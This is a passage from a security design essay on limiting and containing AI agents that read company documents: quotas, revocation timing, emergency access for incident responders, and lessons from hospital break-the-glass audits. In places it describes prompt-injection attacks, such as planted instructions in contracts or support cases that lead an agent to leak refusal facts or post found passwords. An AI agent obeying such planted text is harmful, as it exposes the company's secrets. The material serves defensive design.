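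Blocking by network address was much faster. In all of ERNW's measurements, the services immediately refused requests from a forbidden address. If the contract-review agent always runs from the same few addresses, the company can allow only those, and services that enforce the rule will reject a stolen access token used from any other address. Removing an agent from a group is a poor emergency measure because, according to Microsoft, changes to group membership can take up to a day to reach SharePoint and Exchange.

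The company can also have Microsoft Entra block risky agents automatically, although Entra's risk detections for agents are all offline and therefore slow. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* warns that without a blocking policy, an agent can keep its access indefinitely even after Entra flags it. A policy for agent identities doesn't cover "agent users", a separate type of account that can have its own mailbox, so the company needs a second policy for those.

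AWS checks permissions at every request, so a policy that denies everything also blocks requests made with credentials already issued. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says the change may take a few minutes to take effect. Without such a policy, these credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, and 12 hours by default. If a storage location has its own policy granting the agent access, administrators must add a denial there too.

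AWS also has a button that revokes a role's active sessions. It covers sessions that started before someone pressed it or within about 30 seconds afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. A thief who can still request new sessions can regain access after that. The button also cuts off everyone else using the role, which is another reason to give each agent its own role.

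### What a faster response saves

The table shows how many documents a thief could copy with the contract-review agent's credential before access stops, assuming the bucket starts full and each download uses one SharePoint resource unit.

| Time until access stops | Example | With the agent's bucket | Under SharePoint's limits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | A slower SharePoint revocation in ERNW's tests | 60 | 2,500 |
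| 10 minutes | A prompt response by someone on call | 65 | 37,500 |
| 15 minutes | The longest delay Microsoft gives for continuous access evaluation | 67 | 56,250 |
| 60 minutes | The default life of a Microsoft access token | 90 | 225,000 |
| 8 hours | An overnight theft that staff discover in the morning | 300 | 1.8 million |

Responding in ten minutes instead of eight hours prevents the loss of more than 1.7 million documents without the bucket and 235 with it. A company that has the bucket and responds after eight hours loses less than 1% of the documents it would lose in ten minutes without the bucket.

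Quotas therefore make slow detection much less damaging. Once the thief has used up the initial burst, each extra minute lets them take half a document instead of 3,750. To protect most of the documents in its store, a company with tight quotas may not need staff watching its agents at night.

The company's 100 most valuable documents still need separate protection, because a thief who searched for them could read 60 of them in the first few seconds, before anyone could respond.

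If the agent's access token also works directly at SharePoint, the last column applies, and the speed of revocation matters a great deal.

### When the counter itself fails

If the counter is unavailable, the gateway can't check the limit and has to either allow the read (failing open) or refuse it (failing closed). These terms are easy to confuse because an open circuit breaker blocks access, so a design document should say "allow" or "refuse" instead.

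If the counter is down for an hour and the gateway allows every read, a thief could copy 225,000 documents at SharePoint's limit. If the gateway refuses every read during that hour, about 7,500 legitimate reads have to wait, assuming all 400 agents read as much as the contract-review agent. A thief might also overload the counter on purpose if doing so removed the limits.

Refusing all requests during an outage is the safer default, but the gateway could keep urgent work going by letting each agent read ten documents before refusing the rest. That caps the loss at 4,000 documents even if a thief controls every agent. Each agent must stay with one copy of the gateway, because five copies that each allowed ten documents per agent would raise the cap to 20,000.

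If the service that records which agents are suspended fails, the gateway should keep using the last known state, so that suspended agents stay suspended. It should also store the counts and the breaker's state on disk. Otherwise, restarting the gateway would give a thief a new quota and might restore access.

#### Fallbacks for dependent work

Other workflows may be waiting for the suspended agent. AWS recommends that they detect that it is unavailable and follow a prepared fallback instead of failing with an error. If a purchase needs a contract review, for example, the workflow could mark the contract "not reviewed" and send it to a lawyer.

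The fallback must not treat the missing review as an approval. It also shouldn't automatically pass the job to another agent with its own quota, because if a hidden instruction in the contract caused the trip, the second agent would read it too. Incident responders may need broader exceptions, which the company should prepare separately.

### What refusals reveal

A blocked request can still give an attacker information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to open a protected system file because of a planted instruction. The system blocks it with the message "permission denied". This shows that the file exists, since a missing file would have produced "file not found", and the agent emails that fact to the attacker. A filter that looks for stolen text wouldn't find any in the email.

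One such fact may be of little use, but an attacker can collect many. A hijacked agent might find out which company its employer is planning to buy by asking for folders named after 50 companies. Chinaei also describes attacks that hide the connection, such as using a calculator tool to turn a refusal into a number before sending it out.

Chinaei's remedy records each refusal as an event that may influence what the agent does next. If the agent's next action follows from a refusal, the system blocks that action too. In three hand-built scenarios, this system stopped all three attacks, while a simpler one that checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session stopped none. Only one of the scenarios involved a refusal, and the tests didn't measure how often the system would block legitimate work.

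The rule would work poorly with quotas. It links a refusal only to the next action, so an attacker could get around it by waiting a few steps. It could also block an agent that reached its quota and then properly told a lawyer which contracts it hadn't read.

Less specific refusals avoid much of the problem. The gateway can give the same reply for a forbidden file as for one that doesn't exist, and record the real reason only in its log. Refusals caused by a quota or an empty bucket still need the clearer messages described earlier. If a tripwire suspends the agent, the gateway should reply only that access is suspended, so that a thief can't tell which document was the decoy.

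The data source may also reveal its limits. SharePoint reports an application's remaining allowance once the application has used 80% of it, according to Microsoft's *Prevent throttling in your application by using RateLimit headers in SharePoint Online*. The gateway shouldn't report its own quotas this way.

### Breakers tested on agents

The breaker that Zhang and colleagues built to stop attacks on a company's AI bill gives a rare measure of false trips. It comes with three presets, which include these limits:

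| Limit per session | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive turns that use tools | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Another rule trips the breaker when the text that the model has to process suddenly grows. This rule had the largest effect. Without it, the breaker stopped five of the six types of attack later, after they had cost about 4 to 15 times as much.

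At the moderate setting, the growth rule tripped on only two of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. That rate would still be too high for the invented company, whose target is one false trip a week. If its 400 agents each did five runs a day, it would have about four false trips a day.

The fixed limits did much worse on long tasks. At the moderate setting, the cap on consecutive turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. The contract-review agent would have a similar problem, since opening 30 documents one at a time in a normal run would take twice the 15 tool calls the moderate preset allows. When Zhang and colleagues changed the cap to apply only when the text was also growing, it interrupted none of the 60. However, they had used the same workflows to design the change, and the cost limit still stopped seven of them.

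One experiment raised the spending limit as a task progressed. The software around the model had to verify each milestone, because an attacker could influence the model's own progress reports. Under this flexible limit, 22 of 24 tasks finished, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The fixed limit interrupted nine tasks, each with nine of its ten milestones complete. The flexible limit could rise to $0.16, so the extra money alone might explain the difference. A document quota could work similarly, with the gateway releasing the next 30 documents only after confirming that the run has filed reviews of the last 30.

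Attackers could also abuse the automatic breaker itself. If it accepted alerts from anyone, an attacker could use it to cut off every legitimate agent. Ghifiardi's gateway therefore accepts only signed alerts, and rejects any that are more than 30 seconds old or that it has already received. In tests, it rejected both a forged alert and a repeated one.

### Drills and performance measures

AWS recommends testing the whole containment procedure every quarter, including the snapshot and the fallbacks. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a set of controls for companies' agents, also calls for timed drills every quarter. The framework's switches can stop a single group of agents or all of them, and a drill should cover both.

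Drills should use real agents as well as scripts. When the supercomputer system's developers ran real agents, they found six faults that no scripted job had exposed. In one case, two agents in the same run each started a command that waited forever for input, and their processes stayed alive for about 16 and 24 minutes after they had given their answers.

Four measures show whether the breaker works. The targets are examples for the contract-review agent, except the false-trip target, which covers all 400 agents.

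| Measure | How to take it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Documents lost before the stop | Count the distinct test documents that the tester received | 65 or fewer |
| Containment time | Measure from the tester's first read to the last successful one | 10 minutes or less |
| False trips | Ask agents' owners which cut-offs interrupted legitimate work | One a week or fewer |
| Time to restore | Measure from a false trip to the agent's next normal read | 30 minutes or less in working hours |

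The tester should keep trying to open documents after the breaker reports success. Suppose a tester starts at 10:00 and opens a decoy 90 seconds later, and the gateway blocks the agent at once. The tester then presents the same access token directly to SharePoint and can read documents there until 10:12. The breaker's log would show containment in 90 seconds, but it actually took 12 minutes. The drill has also revealed a way around the gateway. Four drills a year are too few for a meaningful average, so the company should judge itself by the worst result.

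How long it takes to restore the agent's access depends on how the company cut it off. If an administrator disables a user account and then enables it again, Microsoft expects SharePoint to take about 15 minutes to recognise the change and Exchange 35 to 40. An agent that works through such an account and needs email would miss the 30-minute target even if an analyst spotted the false trip immediately. For a trip caused only by an unusual count, the company could suspend the agent at the gateway and leave its account enabled, as long as the agent's credentials work only there.

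## Keeping incident response working

A circuit breaker set to stop thieves can also stop the people and agents investigating a theft. Investigators have to read widely and at short notice, often at night and in folders they have never opened before, which is the same behavior that the thresholds and tripwires described so far are set to detect.

### Why responders look like thieves

After the Salesloft Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues advised victims to search their Salesforce records for the kinds of secrets the thief wanted. Their suggested search terms include "password", "secret", "key" and "AKIA", which begins long-term AWS access keys. They also recommended TruffleHog, a free program that scans text for exposed credentials. But Cloudflare lists TruffleHog among the signs of the attack, because the thief used it to check a Cloudflare API token. A company that blocked every request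 from TruffleHog would also block its own search for exposed secrets.

| Activity | A thief's reason | A responder's reason | Evidence that it is a responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading thousands of documents in a few hours | To copy them before anyone notices | To find out what the thief took | A list of the documents, approved before the reading starts |
| Searching for passwords | To enter other systems | To replace the passwords | A request from the response team's own servers |
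| Counting records | To plan an export | To plan a search | An open incident that covers those records |
| Opening unfamiliar sites | To look for valuable files | To follow the thief's trail | A log showing that the thief opened the same sites |
| Working at three in the morning | To avoid attention | To answer an alarm | The on-call rota |

The evidence in the last column isn't in the reading itself, so the gateway can use it only if the company supplies it.

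### Reading 30,000 support cases

Suppose a thief has copied 30,000 of the invented company's support cases, and a response agent has to read them all to find passwords that customers pasted in. The search would take 75 days at 400 cases a day, or six hours at 5,000 an hour. If the contract-review agent's 30-day quota of 4,000 cases applied on top of the 400-a-day limit, the search would take 215 days, because the agent would use up each quota in ten days and then wait 20 days for the next.

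The thief can use the stolen passwords while the search is under way. If the passwords are spread evenly through the cases, the average one stays undiscovered for more than five weeks at the slower rate and three hours at the faster one. Cloudflare stepped up its investigation on 25 August 2025, replaced its API tokens as soon as it found them, and notified all affected customers by 2 September. A 75-day search starting on 25 August would have ended on 8 November.

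Containment can also cut off the responders. Cloudflare disconnected every outside product from Salesforce, then reconnected them gradually with new secrets. This was sensible, but a response agent that used one of those connections would have lost access to Salesforce just as the search began. A company should therefore give its response agent a separate connection and decide in advance who may keep it open when all the others are closed.

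### The cost of exemptions and the cost of delay

The simplest remedy is to exempt security tools from the limits, but critics object that this creates the most valuable credential in the company. Anyone who stole an exempt agent's credential could copy all 2 million documents in under nine hours at SharePoint's limits, and the theft would look like an investigation. Attackers already look for people with unusual access, as Storm-2949 did when it targeted IT staff among others. The credential may also belong to an outside firm. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency's current guidance, notes that service providers often have privileged access and tells companies to plan for a provider being compromised or having a malicious insider.

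Supporters of exemptions reply that a breach continues while responders wait. NIST also recommends giving everyone with a role in incident response the authority to carry it out. People who can't do urgent work within the rules tend to find a way around them. *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT* (Wang, Smith and Gettinger) describes earlier research on clinicians who found their record system inconvenient and turned to paper notes or spreadsheets on their own machines. A responder who hit a quota might similarly copy support cases to a laptop, where no gateway counts them.

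A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. It measures both costs in documents lost per year:

```
cost of an exemption = chance of theft × documents exposed
cost of limits       = chance of an incident × hours of delay
                       × documents lost per hour of delay
```

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the exempt credential and copies the whole store. The expected loss is then 20,000 documents a year. Suppose also a 20% chance of an incident that requires reading 30,000 cases. The ordinary limits would then delay the response by 75 days less six hours, or 1,794 hours.

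The table adds a third option, emergency access that takes half an hour to approve and covers only the 30,000 cases. Its figures are based on the pessimistic assumption that anyone who steals the response credential always uses a full emergency session.

| Documents lost per hour of delay | Exemption | Ordinary limits | Emergency access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 300 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 17,900 | 305 |
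| 500 | 20,000 | 179,400 | 350 |

The choice between an exemption and ordinary limits depends mainly on how many documents the company loses per hour of delay. The two options lead to equal losses at about 56 documents an hour, which is roughly the average rate at which a thief could take documents over several months by using ten agents up to their 30-day quotas. Delay does little harm if the stolen passwords lead only to accounts with tight limits, so critics of the exemption are right in that case, but its supporters are right if the passwords lead to accounts with no limits, where delay is ruinous.

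Near that point, the choice also depends on the chance of theft. At 50 documents an hour, halving that chance to 0.5% would favor the exemption over the limits, and no company can estimate such a small chance that precisely. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing the whole store as equal to a certain loss of 20,000 documents. A company that might not survive losing its whole store should give that risk more weight.

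Emergency access has a much lower expected loss than either alternative in all three rows, but not if a theft is still running without limits. At 225,000 documents an hour, a half-hour wait has an expected loss of 22,500 documents, which is more than the exemption's. Cutting off a suspected thief should therefore never require approval, but reading documents afterward should.

### Ways to give responders more access

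The next table compares five remedies. Its middle column shows how much a thief could take with the response agent's credential.

| Remedy | What a thief could take | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate response identity with a permanent quota of 5,000 an hour | 40,000 documents in an eight-hour night | The high quota is available every night, although incidents are rare |
| Quota that rises only with an open incident and two approvals | 400 documents a day, or the approved amount during an incident | Approvers are asleep, or approve without checking |
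| Emergency access that expires after eight hours | 40,000 documents at 5,000 an hour | Staff keep renewing it until it is permanent |
| Search inside the store that returns only matches | The matches, possibly including passwords | The search misses secrets written in an unusual way |
| Isolated copy of the affected documents | Everything in the copy, if the isolation fails | Making the copy is itself a bulk export, and staff may forget to delete it |

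A separate identity for incident response is worth having whichever other remedies the company chooses. It keeps an investigation's retrievals out of the contract-review agent's baseline and lets the company suspend a hijacked agent without stopping the response. When there is no incident, the identity should have a quota of 400 documents a day.

Tying a higher quota to an open incident works only if thieves can't open incidents. Many companies let agents create support tickets, so a hijacked agent could create one for itself. The gateway should therefore accept only incidents that a named member of the security team has confirmed. A thief could still wait for a real incident, so each approval should cover only particular documents. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a similar rule for health records, limiting an emergency override to the smallest set of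 records relevant to the emergency.

A time limit needs a document limit as well, because an agent working at SharePoint's own limits can copy most of the store in eight hours.

#### Searching inside the store

Searching inside the document store can remove most of the need for bulk reading. Cloudflare's staff wrote tools that looked for text in the format of a Cloudflare secret and for strings random enough to be keys. If such a scan flagged 300 of the 30,000 cases, the response agent could open all 300 within its ordinary daily quota.

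But a thief who got the results wouldn't have to search for the secrets, so the scan should report the case number and the type of secret, and hide the secret itself. Pattern matching will also miss some secrets, such as a customer's remark that the password is "our street name plus the year", although a language model reading the whole case might recognise it.

#### Working on a copy

For that kind of reading, an isolated copy is usually best. At 1 MB each, the 30,000 cases come to 30 GB, which one application could copy in eight minutes at SharePoint's limits. A storage administrator should make the copy, or restore it from a backup, so the response agent never needs permission to export anything. The agent can then read it at any speed, in an environment with no route to the internet and a fixed deletion date.

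But the copy soon goes out of date, and responders may need to see what a thief is doing in the live store. A reasonable order is to scan first, then read the remaining cases in a copy, and use emergency access for documents that responders have to read in place.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with emergency access to records. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is often too unpredictable for strict access rules, so clinicians need a way past them. The usual solution, commonly called "break the glass" after fire alarms, lets a clinician override the restriction and records the override.

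In several hospitals, staff routinely overrode access controls. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and concluded that staff used its overrides too often for them to count as exceptions. Nobody could feasibly check the log for misuse because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were uninformative. Another Norwegian study, described in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, found that about 45% of the system's users had authorised themselves to open patient records, and that they had opened about half of 100,000 records this way.

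Rostad's thesis also covers eight Norwegian hospitals that had two kinds of override. In one month, staff used the general override, meant for legitimate needs that the rules hadn't foreseen, 54,096 times, accounting for about 17% of all record views. They used the emergency override 67 times. Giving staff a separate route for ordinary exceptions may have kept emergency overrides rare enough to review, but it didn't make the general overrides any easier to review.

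A Portuguese hospital tried to discourage overrides with a warning. By law, only certain specialists could open reports containing genetic information. From May 2009, the system warned other staff about the law and the possible consequences, and made them give a reason before going ahead. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues) reports that these staff made 5,608 attempts up to the end of 2012 and went ahead in 55% of them.

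The warning evidently had an effect, but it's unclear from the log whether it deterred curious staff or doctors who needed the report. Staff outside the authorised group still made 91% of attempts. The most common reason they typed in themselves was that they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test, which suggests the list of authorised staff was too short.

The reasons users gave for overrides were poor evidence. One of the three heaviest users chose "urgency" for 134 of 137 overrides, another claimed to belong to the authorised group all 131 times, and the third typed the same justification 124 times.

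Australian law allows emergency access to the national health record only for a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Implementation scope of ANAO recommendations* (2020). Avant's *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?* reports that the Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* (2019) found that only 8.2% of uses of emergency access were as intended. The Digital Health Agency had written to health providers to ask about the circumstances, but had taken no further steps over possible breaches of privacy.

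Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, later surveyed healthcare providers about the same function. *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* reports that only 5% of respondents gave no authorised reason for using it. The survey measured whether providers could name a valid reason when the regulator asked, and they may not have had one each time, so this result isn't directly comparable with the audit's far worse figure. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs, so most would have had trouble checking whether each use was justified.

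These rates don't carry over directly to a company's response team, because a clinician could usually override a restriction alone and within seconds, while the remedies above require two other people to agree. Those people can still start approving requests out of habit, so the company should count approvals. If responders need emergency access more than about once a month, or repeatedly ask for the same folder, the ordinary limits are probably wrong.

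#### Setting limits that responders can live with

Limits can be wrong from the start because people judge access differently in the abstract than when they imagine a specific situation. Wang and colleagues put 13 access questions to 164 hospital staff. One group answered them as general rules, while the other imagined being in the situation. The group that imagined the situation wanted looser access in seven scenarios and tighter access in two, both of which involved access by non-medical staff. There was no significant difference between the groups in the other four.

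The people who made the rules in this experiment also used the system, so consulting responders may not be enough. The company could instead run a drill with a specific scenario, such as 30,000 support cases at one in the morning with customers waiting, and base the emergency limits on what responders actually read.

#### Reviewing every use

Reviewing every use is practical only if overrides are rare or software narrows them down. At a German university hospital, Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018, *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*) used software to sort more than 60,000 accesses into plausible and questionable ones, so the data protection officer could focus on the latter instead of checking random samples. Checks can also be fast. In one trial (*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*), a medical centre's monitoring system flagged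 444 employees over seven months, and 219 of them, chosen at random, received an email warning the same night.

### A complete emergency procedure

The invented company's procedure might begin at 1:00 on a Sunday morning, when an analyst discovers that a thief has copied 30,000 support cases.

1. The analyst suspends the credential the thief used. This needs no approval.
2. The analyst opens an incident, and the on-call manager confirms it and becomes the incident lead. The lead requests emergency access, stating which cases the response agent must read, why, and for how long.
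3. Two people approve the request, one from the security team and one from the department that owns the cases. Neither may be the person who made it. Each phones the lead on a number from a list kept offline, because groups such as BlackFile impersonate IT staff. If an approver doesn't answer within ten minutes, the next person on the rota takes over.
4. The gateway lets the response agent read the listed cases at up to 5,000 an hour, for at most eight hours and from one network address. Its ordinary limits still apply to everything else.
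5. The gateway notifies the whole security team and both approvers by text message. Anyone who doesn't recognise the request can cancel the access immediately.
6. The agent writes each secret's type and location to a restricted list. It can't send messages or use any credential it finds. Staff start replacing passwords as soon as the first results arrive, while one person watches the count of documents read.
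7. Access ends after 30,000 cases, after eight hours or when the lead closes the incident, whichever comes first. More time requires a new request and new approvals. The lead checks that the gateway has restored the limit of 400 a day.
8. On the next working day, someone who neither requested nor approved the access compares the gateway's log with the request and asks about every difference. That person also confirms that staff have replaced the exposed passwords and deleted any copies of the cases.

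If the approvals take half an hour and the reading takes six, the search is over by 7:30.

The support cases may contain decoys, which the agent can't avoid if it reads every case. While the access lasts, the gateway should record reads of decoys in the listed cases without tripping the breaker. Reading a decoy anywhere else should still trip it. Planted credentials also help test how thorough the search is. If the company has hidden ten fake keys in the cases and the agent reports only seven, it has probably missed some real ones too. Nobody should tell the agent which keys are fake, and staff can remove the fake keys from its report afterwards.

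An outside response firm should follow the same procedure. NIST recommends that contracts state which decisions a provider may make alone, such as whether to deactivate a service immediately to contain an incident. The contract can let the firm suspend credentials at any time but give it read access only during an incident.

### When the approval system is down or compromised

An attacker may disable the approval system, or it may fail in the same outage as other systems. NIST advises companies to keep procedures for processes they might need in an emergency, such as redeploying the main authentication platform. It adds that companies can test procedures periodically and use them to train staff.

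For an outage, the company could keep two emergency accounts that don't depend on its usual sign-in system. Each needs a security key, and the two keys are kept in safes at different sites. The gateway grants access only if two people sign in with both keys within an hour. It applies the same caps of 5,000 documents an hour and 30,000 in total, and alerts the whole security team. The people involved write down the request, the reason and the times on paper, and enter them in the incident record later.

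The manual override that AWS recommends for quarantining or restoring agents needs the same independence. If it relies on the same sign-in system as the automatic cut-off, a failure in that system disables both.

A compromised approval system is more dangerous than a broken one, because it may continue to grant requests that look genuine. An approval that the named approver doesn't remember giving is a strong warning, which is why the gateway sends its notices by a separate channel. The incident lead should then take these steps:

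1. Set the gateway to reject all approvals from the system, and cancel every emergency access that is still open.
2. Confirm the identities of the other responders in person, or by phoning numbers from the offline list.
3. Continue the investigation with the two emergency accounts.
4. If the gateway or the main sign-in system may be compromised too, stop using both and work on a copy restored from a backup, in an environment with its own accounts.
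5. Rebuild the approval system, then review every request it has approved since the earliest sign of the compromise.

The company's quarterly drills should include opening the safes. A key that has stopped working, or a safe that only one absent person can open, is much easier to fix before an incident.

### Agents that investigate

Software agents suit much of this work because they can read 5,000 cases an hour through the night. As with ordinary quotas, the emergency limit needs to apply to the combined total for all agents working on an incident, so that ten agents can't read ten times the limit.

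A response agent also reads a lot of text attackers have written, including phishing emails, malicious files and support cases. An attacker could hide an instruction in one of 30,000 cases to ignore a certain account or post the passwords the agent has found. A response agent should therefore have fewer ways to send information out than an ordinary agent, even though it may read far more. If it can write only a case number, a type of secret and a position in the text, a hidden instruction can make it miss or misreport secrets but not leak them. A second scan with ordinary pattern-matching software, which doesn't follow instructions, can catch some of the secrets the agent misses.

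Agents should not count as approvers either, because the same planted text might deceive both the agent requesting access and the agent approving it. They also should not close incidents on their own, since the language models in Canale's tests dismissed many real attacks.

### Attackers who trip breakers on purpose

An attacker who can't get past a circuit breaker may try to use it against the defenders, for example by using up the company's shared cap of 80,000 documents a day. A thief who controlled 200 agents could do this without any of them exceeding its quota, and the response agent would then have to stop with the rest. Responders therefore need a reserve outside the shared cap, such as an emergency allowance of 30,000 documents per incident. The two approvals keep thieves from drawing on it.

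Failed sign-ins could give an attacker an easier way to disable the response agent. If ten wrong passwords suspended an identity, anyone who knew the agent's account name could suspend it without stealing anything. Only activity after a successful sign-in should trip the breaker. Failed attempts should raise an alert and slow further attempts from the same address.

An attacker could also plant an instruction for the response agent to open a decoy outside the listed cases. During an incident, the gateway refuses that read because the emergency access doesn't cover it. The agent has exposed no document, so the company can stop the affected task run, set aside the case that contained the instruction and continue with the others in a new run. If the same request comes from an unfamiliar network address, someone has probably stolen the credential, and the breaker should suspend the whole identity.

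Exempting the response agent from suspension would prevent this kind of sabotage, but it would recreate the credential that critics of exemptions worry about. A safer option is to keep a second response identity, with its own key on a separate server, inactive until a person switches it on. An attacker would then have to trip the breakers on both identities to stop the automated search, and responders could still work on an isolated copy.

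An attacker can also trip many breakers at once as a distraction. If 50 agents are made to open decoys within an hour, the security team may be busy investigating those suspensions while the real theft continues through another account. The invented company expects about one false trip a week, so even five in an hour should lead it to bring in more staff. The team should first investigate the accounts that are still reading documents and leave the tripped agents suspended, which interrupts their work but prevents them from taking more documents. Resetting all 50 at once to clear the backlog could restore the thief's access.
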